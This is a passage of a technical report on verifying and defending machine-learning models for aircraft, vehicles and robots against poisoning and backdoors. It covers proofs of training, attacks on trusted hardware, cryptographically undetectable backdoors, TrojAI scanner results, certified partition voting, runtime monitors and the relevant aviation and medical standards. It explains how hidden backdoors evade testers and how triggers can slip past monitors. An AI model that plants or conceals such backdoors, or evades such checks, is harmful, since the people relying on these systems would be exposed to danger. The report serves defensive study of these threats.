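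| System | Model | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes |
| Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million | 70.1 seconds |
| *zkDL* | 8-layer network, 10 million | Under 1 second |
| *VeriLoRA* | Adapters for language models of 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapters, size of language model not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |

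These times come from different hardware, networks and batch sizes, so they aren't a fair comparison of the systems. The first figure has also fallen, to 882 seconds for the same system, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Xia and colleagues say *VeriLoRA* takes about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary training step.

Zouzou and colleagues trained their runway detector with 100 passes through 11,546 images. With batches of 16, that would be about 72,000 steps, and proving them at 882 seconds each would take two years. At *zkDL*'s speed, with batches of 64, the proof would take about five hours. Either proof could take much longer in practice, because runway photographs are much larger than the small images researchers usually use in such tests, and a detector does more than a classifier. A proof for a small detector no longer looks absurd, but nobody in this group has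 produced one.

Even a valid proof of training leaves gaps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that proof-of-training systems prove a version of the training that uses exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas GPUs normally round. The supplier would therefore have to deliver the weights from that version, not those from an ordinary run on the same data.

The random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, is another gap. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn that a supplier who chooses the seed can bias the model while following the algorithm correctly. They propose proving that the model is close to the mathematically best one. This works only for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, so it doesn't cover neural network training. A buyer could instead insist on choosing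 the seed after the supplier has committed to the data.

### Cheaper proofs that cover less

Liang and colleagues' method proves how a finished model scores, but not how it was trained. The supplier commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the supplier proves the result. Because the weights are already fixed, the supplier can't tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for language models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, plus a few minutes or more to commit to the weights. They got these estimates by adding up timings of the main operations on artificial numbers, not by timing complete proofs.

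This would help with the leaked acceptance tests described earlier, but it provides no information about the training data. If the supplier is willing to hand over the weights, the buyer doesn't need this cryptography. The supplier can send a hash of the model before the buyer chooses the test images, and the buyer can then run the test itself.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which lets a supplier prove that the committed weights came from the committed data, then answer an auditor's later questions about either with further proofs. An auditor could ask, for instance, how many night images the dataset contains. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit as taking 328 seconds per training step for an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters.

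Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking only random samples of a very large training run. The trainer would publish fingerprints of the data, the design and the starting weights before training, then of intermediate results during training. Independent devices would record the traffic between machines so the trainer couldn't fake a run. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. They also list 13 unsolved problems.

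### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment replaces most of that mathematics with trust in a chip. The hardware isolates the training program, encrypts its memory, and signs a report containing a hash of the code it loaded. The program can add hashes of the dataset and the finished weights. The buyer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the code is the version both sides agreed on. Training runs at close to normal speed, and the supplier can keep its data private. AICert, one of several systems Erfan and colleagues mention, links the training settings, dataset hashes and finished model in this way.

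Signed training reports can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, because the attacker can then sign reports for training that never took place in protected hardware.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each team put a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM board cost about $50 and redirected encrypted data to get past the protections of Intel and AMD processors. The WireTap and TEE.fail teams spent less than $1,000 each and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. The TEE.fail team also showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

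Chip makers generally don't promise to stop an attacker who has physical access to the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's stated protection for its H100 GPU excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and trusts the data centre's guards, but it poorly suits a buyer checking a supplier, because the supplier may own the server. The buyer would be better off insisting that training happen in a data centre the supplier doesn't control, although a key stolen from another machine could still be used to forge a convincing attestation report.

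The report also identifies the code but doesn't establish its quality. If the training environment includes a compromised package, the chip will still sign an accurate hash of that environment. Somebody has to compare that hash with the hash of an environment they have already examined.

### Checking each step by the strongest available method

Cesarano and Monperrus propose separating the steps a verifier can repeat from the rest of the process. Preparing the data, saving the model in a particular format and quantising it normally give the same output every time, so a verifier can rerun those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step then has to rely on attestation.

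For a runway detector, the buyer would start with the supplier's original images and runway coordinates, rerun the labelling and filtering programs, and check that the hash of the result matched that of the dataset named in the training record. After training, the buyer would quantise the full-precision weights and compare the result with the file meant for the aircraft. If the supplier's converter had added a backdoor, the two files would differ. Both parties need the same software versions, and the buyer's copy of the converter must not be compromised too. Any manual step, such as removing bad images during LARD's coordinate correction, needs a saved list of decisions because no program can repeat it.

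The division leaves fewer steps where an attacker could go undetected, but poisoning is still possible during training, the step with the weakest evidence. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that comparing outputs was "ruled out" for trained models. Donaghy and colleagues released Open-1B five months later. If a small detector is trained in deterministic mode, a buyer or independent auditor with access to the data and the right GPU could already use a hash to check the training step too. For large models, or where the data must stay secret, attestation remains the practical choice.

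### What a perfect proof would establish

Suppose a supplier provided a proof with no flaws at all. The buyer would know that

$$W = T(D, W_0, c, r)$$

where W is the delivered weights, T the training procedure, D the committed dataset, W₀ the starting weights, c the code and settings, and r the random seed. The proof would rule out undisclosed training data and later edits to the weights. It would not show that any of the inputs was sound.

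If D contains a mislabelled runway or a poisoned demonstration, the proof confirms only that the model trained on it.

A proof of fine-tuning takes the starting weights W₀ as given, so it does not detect a backdoor already in the downloaded base model. To rule one out, the buyer would need a similar proof of the base model's training from random initialization, and would then need to examine the data used in that training. Among large language models, Open-1B comes with such a record, but the public COCO weights that runway researchers start from generally do not.

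Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit lets an auditor be certain which biases a model may have, though it doesn't remove them. That holds only if the auditor can read the training data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the buyer sees only a fingerprint of the data, so a supplier could prove that it ran every training step correctly on images that no outsider has examined.

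## Testing, scanning and containment when the records are in order

Even a flawless training record can't show that the data and the base model were clean, so it is worth scanning the finished model for crude backdoors. But cryptographers have shown that an attacker can hide a more sophisticated backdoor from any practical test, and for a few simple kinds of network, even from someone who has the weights. A manufacturer can also train the model in a way that limits the effect of a few bad examples, and restrict how much control the model has over the machine.

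### Backdoors that inspection can't find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could build a backdoor into the model, then sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

To hide the backdoor from testers, the company can use a digital signature. It keeps the private key and adds a signature check, which needs only the public key, alongside the original model h. The check treats one part of every input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ:

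$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the original model processes them. To activate the backdoor, the attacker writes a valid signature into unimportant digits of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount. To find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature.

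This works for any model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most of cryptography. Even somebody who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one, as they could if the trigger were an object such as a mug on a table.

An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide. They do show how to build one as a shallow neural network, so adding it wouldn't make a deep model deeper. They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but further training doesn't change its weights. That would protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, although a developer would presumably notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

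Their other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, the network's design and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier feature models, whose single hidden layer has random weights that training never adjusts. The attacker draws those weights from a slightly different distribution built around a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to any input flips the model's answer, and the trigger is easy to copy because it is the same for every input. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard enough to base encryption on. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

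The attacker in these constructions runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training that lets the supplier choose the random seed would therefore miss the backdoor.

A YOLO runway detector has many trained layers, so the proof that a backdoor can be hidden from inspectors who hold the weights doesn't cover it. The signature method still applies, but the attacker must control the input's exact values, and camera noise would ruin an ordinary signature. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes could make the trigger more tolerant of noise. Even then, the attacker would probably have to alter the image between the camera and the model, because an object beside the runway can't set exact pixel values.

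### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing hands without checking for germs first. The method avoids querying the model directly on the input that matters.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program do all three operations in

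$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)$$

The program now receives only random-looking pairs, so each operation is right about 85% of the time and all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who made the program fail on one particular pair would gain nothing, because the user would almost never submit that pair.

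The method needs a known rule that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work when the correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" one, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, so they can hold even if the supplier is malicious. When they hold, the cleaned answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. Nobody knows such a rule for finding runways in photographs, and the result is best read as a proof that it is possible in principle to remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

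Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to images. The user adds random noise to several copies of the input and combines the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises backdoors that need only a change to the input that is small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives it, or make the model wrong on every input near a chosen one. A trigger such as a traffic cone changes far more of the image than any tolerable amount of noise could hide.

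### What scanners catch

Most attackers won't use cryptography, so ordinary backdoors are still worth looking for. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to develop scanners for them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. Government and university teams trained clean and backdoored models for a series of contests. Research groups then submitted scanners, which the US standards agency NIST ran on models the groups hadn't seen.

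Two approaches to scanning emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast and works best on small models when the scanner's developers have similar clean and backdoored models to learn from. In trigger inversion, the scanner takes each answer an attacker might want and searches for a small change that produces that answer when applied to many different inputs. If a tiny patch makes the model classify almost every sign as a speed limit sign, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, although it takes much more computation.

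The main measure of success was AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the best trigger-inversion results.

| Models scanned | Best AUC in each contest |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents in a simple simulated world | 1.00 |
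| Android malware detectors | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | 0.71 |
| Language models | 1.00 |

A manufacturer needs to know what share of backdoored models a scanner catches at a given false-alarm rate, and an AUC alone is not enough to work that out. If the scores for clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, a scanner with an AUC of 0.93 would catch about 67% of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate, or about 40% at a 1% rate.

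Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when backdoors are rare. In one set of TrojAI models, half were backdoored (144 of 288). If one in 1,000 downloaded models were backdoored, the same scanner would flag about 75 clean models for every backdoored one it caught. The scanner could still help a manufacturer choose which models to examine more closely, but a flag would be weak evidence against any one supplier.

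Some false alarms come from real weaknesses. A clean model may learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. A manufacturer would want to know about them, but they make it harder to prove that someone tampered with the model.

The high scores also depend on testing scanners on familiar kinds of models. Several teams' scanners did well in the image contest they were built for but poorly in related ones. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could also make them less accurate. The object-detection and language-model contests used models fine-tuned from public ones, which makes detection easier for a scanner that can compare the weights with a clean original. A manufacturer has no such original if it suspects the public base model itself.

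An attacker can also settle for a less reliable backdoor, which some scanners detect less well. The leading scanners for language models had perfect AUCs on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried four of these scanners on less reliable backdoors, the worst did little better than guessing, though that test involved only 12 models. In a larger comparison on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical scanner's AUC by less than 0.05. Robot backdoors are often among the less reliable ones. Li and colleagues' attack on a physical arm, for example, succeeded in half of the trials.

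Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger. That assumption may not hold when the trigger is a robot's starting pose or a particular arrangement of cones, or when a backdoor has several triggers. Syeda and Elmahallawy report that their switchable backdoors in robot models cut one detector's success rate from 96–98% to 1–18%, but that two other tests still flagged most of the attacks.

Finding a backdoor doesn't mean that anyone can remove it cleanly. TrojAI scored attempts at removal by a measure called fidelity:

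$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack's success rate, so a method scores well only if it both suppresses the backdoor and keeps the model useful. On image classifiers, simple pruning of the weights scored 0.52. The report lists the score for a method from SRI International as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. This method compares the network's internal activity on each new input with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects anything abnormal. The attack still worked about 7% of the time. SRI trained the method on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a manufacturer is unlikely to have a similar collection for its own detector. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved.

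### Training that tolerates a known number of bad examples

A developer who trains the model can guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoned examples without having to detect them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced partition aggregation, in which the developer splits the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' votes on every new input. Inserting or removing one training example changes only one part, so it can affect only one vote.

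In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. If the winner leads by g votes, the result is therefore safe against any r changes with

$$r < \frac{g}{2}$$

Suppose 100 models vote, with 70 for "runway", 25 for "taxiway" and 5 for other answers. The lead is 45, so any 22 insertions or removals leave "runway" ahead, 48 to 47 at worst. A 23rd could reverse the result. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered image may land in a different part, so the result is guaranteed to hold for up to 11 altered images.

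The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designs the examples, as long as the developer follows two rules. First, the developer must choose the part for each example using only the example itself, because otherwise one new image could move all the others to different parts. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values and use the total to choose the part. Second, training must be deterministic, with a fixed seed and a fixed order, because otherwise retraining alone could change votes.

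The guarantee for each test image depends on how clearly the models agree about it. The table shows how much poison the method provably tolerates for at least half of the test images. The figures for flipped labels come from a variant in which every model can train on all the images but only its own share of the labels.

| Dataset | Inserted or removed images | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
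| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of it. On MNIST, the variant for flipped labels still classified more than 93% of images correctly, but ordinary networks usually exceed 99% on this very easy task. The loss is greater when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies data on linked items, such as papers that cite one another. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the researchers could split the smaller datasets into only about 10 parts, which gave hardly any usable protection against even one poisoned label or link.

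A runway detector would face the same problem. Zouzou and colleagues trained theirs on 11,546 images. To tolerate 250 inserted images, the vote would need a lead of more than 500. That would require at least 501 models, each trained on about 23 images, and the aircraft would have to run all of them on every frame.

Rare classes are even harder to protect. Dahme's attack relabelled 48 of roughly 182 truck recordings as cars. Resisting it would take at least 97 models that all agree, even if each flipped label could affect only one model. Each model would then have, on average, fewer than two truck recordings to learn from.

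Later work gets more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a method that strengthens the guarantee even though it uses each example in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) accounts for how hard each model is to change, instead of assuming that one flipped label is enough to change it. If the models are robust, splitting the data into a few parts can give a stronger guarantee than splitting it into many, though the exact calculation works only for very wide networks and flipped labels. Further gains may be small. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn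 from as few examples as possible.

The guarantee covers ordinary poisoning and also backdoors that depend on poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. If the lead on an image containing a trigger is large enough, the result of the vote will be the same as it would have been with clean training. But if the developer starts all k models from the same downloaded weights, a backdoor in those weights could change every model's vote.

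The count also becomes useless if an attacker controls a whole supplier. LARD 2.0 draws on five image sources, so compromising one could affect about a fifth of its images. A developer could train one model per source and have the models vote. An attacker who compromised one source would then control only one vote in five, and a unanimous decision would stand even if two sources were compromised. It would be hard, though, to get good accuracy from a model trained on only one simulator or map service.

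All of this applies to choices from a fixed list of answers. A runway detector also outputs the coordinates of a box, which a simple majority vote among models can't determine.

### Voting on actions

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends partition voting to controllers trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recordings of past behaviour instead of live trial and error. Each recording, called a trajectory, lists the states a machine was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received. COPA assigns each whole trajectory to one part of the training data, trains a controller on each part, and has the controllers vote on the next action.

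For a single decision, the guarantee works as before. If enough controllers vote to brake for a pedestrian, a limited number of poisoned trajectories can't change that decision. But a controller makes many decisions in a row, and one changed action leads to a different state, where the votes may be closer. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest total reward that a given amount of poison could cause. Their program determines which actions the attacker could force in each state, follows all the resulting paths, and finds the worst one.

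In the video game Pong, a wrong move usually does little harm until the ball is about to reach the paddle, and the vote may be close at that moment. COPA can add up the votes from several recent moments, assuming that the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next. This often increases the winning action's lead. With summed votes, finding the exact worst-case reward is NP-complete, so COPA calculates a safe but possibly pessimistic bound.

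COPA handles only a fixed set of actions, such as "left", "right" and "brake". The robot arms described earlier take seven continuous numbers, so a developer would have to divide their movements into discrete steps or find another way to combine the votes. The reward guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the environment after training. If somebody puts a trigger in front of the machine, the guarantee for single decisions can still apply, but the calculated minimum reward no longer does.

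### Keeping the learned part within limits

If a backdoor might survive all of this, the remaining option is to limit the damage. A monitor checks each action the learned controller proposes and hands over to a conventional fallback controller when the action is unsafe:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } a_{\text{learned}} \in S(\hat{x}) \\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

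Here x̂ is the monitor's own estimate of the situation, and S(x̂) is the set of actions it accepts. Engineers can write the monitor as ordinary software that is short enough to review line by line.

The strictest kind of monitor has the correct answer in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for aircraft collision avoidance. The standard solution is a table that gives the best advice, such as "climb" or "turn left", for every combination of positions and speeds. Even a much-reduced version takes at least 4 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A small neural network can learn most of the table, but some of its answers will be wrong.

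Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every entry in simplified versions of the table and stored the correct advice wherever a network got it wrong. In flight, the software would round the situation to the nearest entry, then use the stored correction if there was one and the network otherwise.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
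| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The study is about honest errors, but the same check would defeat a backdoor. The network only receives inputs that the engineers have already tested, so an attacker has no untested input in which to hide a trigger. The check would work even against the undetectable backdoors, because it compares answers and doesn't depend on recognising tampering. The engineers do have to test the exact network they install, and trust the original table and the software that does the rounding and lookup.

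The guarantee covers the table's entries, and rounding could give poor advice for situations between them. The real collision-avoidance systems are also much larger. One part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version.

This approach can't work for a camera. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, and no table lists the right answer for each. A monitor for a vision system has to use looser limits, and a backdoor can work within them.

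The steering drift calculated earlier, half a degree per second at 72 km/h, would stay within any reasonable steering limit, because a gentle bend requires several times that rate of turn. A monitor that measured the car's position in the lane independently and allowed half a metre of error would step in after about 2.4 seconds. That would stop the car from leaving the lane, but a backdoor could still hold it 40 centimetres off centre for as long as the trigger was in view.

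The monitor also needs its own source of information. If it takes the runway's position from the same detector as the autopilot, it will accept a wrong approach as correct. Comparing the detector's position with satellite navigation would expose a large error, but the monitor has to tolerate the normal disagreement between the two, and an attacker could keep the error just below that level. The comparison is also unavailable when the vision system is the only working source of position.

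Checking several images in a row gives less protection than it seems. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The software looks at 12 successive detection results before confirming a sign. If the detector missed a sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the chance of missing it in all 12 would be one in a trillion. But a sticker that activates a backdoor would be in all 12 images, and the detector could miss the sign in every one.

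Pai defines a model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong, assuming that inputs occur as they would in normal use. An attacker who chooses the input breaks that assumption, so a low calculated probability doesn't mean the aircraft is protected against a trigger. The aircraft in this example relies for protection on the pilot, who is still responsible for seeing the sign. The warning system is only an extra layer, and the safety assessment rates its loss as minor.

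A monitor will also miss harm done entirely through permitted movements. Huang and colleagues' backdoored arm picked up the wrong object and put it on a plate. Limits on speed, force and reach would have allowed every movement, although they would reduce the danger to anyone nearby. To block the attack, the monitor would need access to the user's request and a way to recognise the requested object without relying on the same model.

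An attacker can also exploit the fallback. If a trigger makes the learned controller output a clearly unsafe command, the monitor will correctly reject it and may stop the vehicle. If the trigger were a few traffic cones, an attacker could use them to stop cars on a motorway at will. The manufacturer therefore needs a fallback that is safe at the moment of takeover, such as slowing down while staying in lane, and that doesn't depend on the rejected model.

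## What aviation, medical-device and vehicle rules require of outside data, models and tools

Nobody can prove that a trained model is free of backdoors, so regulators have to decide what other evidence to accept. They faced a milder version of this problem long before machine learning, when manufacturers began to rely on navigation data, compilers and software libraries from other companies. The older rules were meant mainly to catch honest mistakes. The newer rules for learning systems also mention deliberate attacks, but most don't have legal force yet.

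### Navigation data

An airliner's flight computer uses a database of runways, radio beacons and routes. The supplier normally reissues this database every 28 days. Surveyors measure each runway, and a national authority publishes the coordinates. One company then compiles the data from many countries, and another may convert it for a particular make of equipment.

DO-200B, from the US standards body RTCA, covers this chain. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-76A. Each company agrees with its customer how accurate, complete and up to date the data must be, and how to trace it to its origin. It then documents how it receives, assembles, converts and distributes the data, and how it checks each step.

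The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews a supplier's process against DO-200B and issues a letter of acceptance. A Type 1 letter covers data that isn't tied to particular equipment, while a Type 2 letter also covers compatibility with named equipment. The European Union issues certificates of the same two types. The next company in the chain can rely on the letter or certificate instead of repeating the audit, although neither guarantees that every coordinate in every release is correct. No equivalent letter or certificate exists for suppliers of training images.

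The International Civil Aviation Organization classifies aeronautical data by how dangerous its corruption would be. Its tables have traditionally given each class a maximum probability of corruption.

| Class | Chance that corrupted data would severely endanger the aircraft | Maximum probability of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High | 10⁻⁸ |
| Essential | Low | 10⁻⁵ |
| Routine | Very low | 10⁻³ |

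The position of a runway threshold is critical data, which surveyors must measure to within a metre. The OurAirports coordinates used for LARD's labels were typically a few metres off before Bougacha and colleagues corrected them. A manufacturer could therefore hold a runway's coordinates to a much stricter standard in the navigation database than in the training labels.

The probabilities in the table don't describe the risk from an attacker. A 32-bit CRC catches random damage reliably enough to meet the limit for critical data, but it doesn't stop an attacker, so the chain also needs signatures or hashes from a trusted source.

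Navigation data is also easier to check than training data. A surveyor can measure the correct value of every coordinate, but a set of runway images can have perfect labels and still lack the conditions in which the detector will fail.

### Tools that could introduce a mistake

A tool such as a compiler can introduce an error into flight software even if the programmer made none. Aviation developers must qualify any tool that replaces or shortens a required step if they don't check its output. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets the level of qualification based on how serious a failure of the software would be and what the tool could do wrong. A companion standard, DO-330, lists the evidence required for each level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

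| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool's output becomes part of the product | Tool checks the product, and its result also justifies skipping other steps | Tool could only fail to detect an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

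At TQL-5, the user shows that the tool does its stated job in the user's own setup, without needing to know how the maker developed it. At TQL-1, the evidence is close to what DO-178C requires for the most critical flight software.

A training program belongs in the first column because the weights it produces are installed on the aircraft. For a level C detector, the program would need TQL-3, which requires records of how its developers specified, designed and tested it. It's hard to imagine anyone assembling those records for the hundreds of millions of lines of code that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, or even for the smaller part that a runway detector uses.

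The alternative is to check the tool's output. This is feasible for quantisation, because a second, independently written program can repeat the conversion. It is much harder for training, because no test of the finished weights can rule out a backdoor. An exact rerun would show that the weights came from the stated code and data, but if both runs used the same compromised package, both would produce the same fault.

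ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar result by rating each tool on whether a fault in it could introduce or hide an error and on how likely the developer is to prevent or detect that error. The rating, called a tool confidence level, runs from TCL1, which requires no qualification, to TCL3. The developer can qualify a tool by validating it, assessing how its makers developed it, showing that they followed a safety standard, or citing a record of successful use.

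A record of successful use counts only for the version that was used. This limit is useful because the malicious releases of Ultralytics and LiteLLM were published under the names of popular projects with good reputations but, as new versions, had no record of their own. Validation offers less protection against an attacker, because a converter that misbehaves only when converting a particular model would pass ordinary test cases.

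### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, defines software of unknown provenance (SOUP) as generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. A neural network downloaded from a public hub seems to fit this definition, although the standard was written with ordinary programs in mind.

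The manufacturer has to record the component's name, maker and exact version. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also state what the component is supposed to do, what hardware and software it needs, and whether any of its published faults could create a hazard. The manufacturer also plans how to handle updates, fixes and the end of support.

None of this shows how the component was made. The standard allows for the possibility that the manufacturer may never know, and relies on the design of the rest of the device to control the risk. Pretrained models often lack even a list of published faults, as Erfan and colleagues found on Hugging Face. A backdoor would appear on such a list only after someone had found it.

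### What EASA asks about attacks on data

EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, goes further than these older standards in its machine-learning guidance. Its Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, sets numbered objectives for systems that assist people or work with them. Because engineers can't trace each weight to a written requirement, they have to provide evidence about the data and the training process instead, an approach EASA calls learning assurance.

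Three of the objectives concern security. Under IS-01, the manufacturer identifies security risks that could affect safety, for each AI-based system "and its data sets". The paper suggests considering poisoning, adversarial examples, and attacks in which someone sends a model many chosen inputs to learn how it behaves. Under IS-02, the manufacturer documents how it will reduce those risks, and under IS-03 it verifies that the measures work.

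EASA mentions STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning. STRIP blends an input with several other images and compares the model's answers. For an ordinary photograph, the answer changes depending on which image is blended in. If the answer hardly changes, the input may contain a trigger that overrides everything else. STRIP could therefore help find poisoned images in a training set. But because it needs an input that contains the trigger, it won't reveal a backdoor inherited from a base model if the trigger appears nowhere in the manufacturer's own images.

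EASA writes that no protection measures have proved effective in all cases and that a learning system's defences may weaken faster than those of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants such systems to fail safely under an unforeseen attack. A monitor with a conventional backup, like those described in the previous section, can make up for some gaps in the evidence about training. But EASA doesn't allow manufacturers to use this kind of mitigation to make up for gaps in the security objectives.

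Under a separate provision, ORG-02, the whole organisation should keep assessing security risks during design, production and operation. ORG-02 describes dataset poisoning as "unauthorised alterations" of the training, validation and test sets. A narrow reading of that phrase would exclude a contractor who deliberately mislabels images it was hired to label, or a website owner who replaces a picture on their own site. IS-01 describes poisoning more broadly, as an attacker altering data to change the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

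### Outside data, labels and test sets

EASA's data objectives build directly on the rules for navigation data. For Objective DA-04, the manufacturer writes data quality requirements, starting from ED-76A and adding topics such as labelling and the independence of the test set. The requirements must cover where the data came from, how to trace it through every later operation, and how to prevent corruption in storage and transmission.

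Objective DM-01 allows both open data and data bought under contract. Tracing outside data all the way back may be impossible, so EASA lets a manufacturer treat a later stage as the origin if it explains how others managed the data up to that point. A manufacturer using LARD, for example, might start from the published release and would then have to explain how the dataset's makers rendered the images and corrected the runway coordinates. The manufacturer and regulator work out between them how convincing the explanation must be, and a weak one would hide the stage where the wrong coordinates entered.

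A manufacturer may also hire another company to label its data, but it must still write and review the labelling instructions itself and set the quality the supplier must achieve. EASA asks for special attention to checking the labels because they serve as the ground truth for training. The paper's list of possible data errors includes faulty sensors, reliance on a single source, careless cleaning and mistakes by annotators, all of which can happen by accident. Checks for such errors would probably catch a clumsy attacker, but random sampling could miss one who mislabelled as few examples as Dahme did.

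For traceability, the manufacturer links each dataset unambiguously to its source data, including any intermediate versions, and shows that every operation in between is reproducible. It also keeps the raw data, the final datasets and the tools that transformed them under version control. An auditor could then repeat each step and find where a label changed. These records are some of the most useful evidence against tampering in the paper, although the requirement would be equally sensible without any threat of attack.

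In safety-related systems, the test set must share no data points with the training or validation sets. Ideally it consists of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at the aircraft's performance limits. LARD 2.0 would fit this standard poorly because its images come from map services and flight simulators, not from cameras on aircraft. EASA warns that developers who change the data or the training in response to a failed test may need a new test set, because they have now learned from the old one.

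### The training environment

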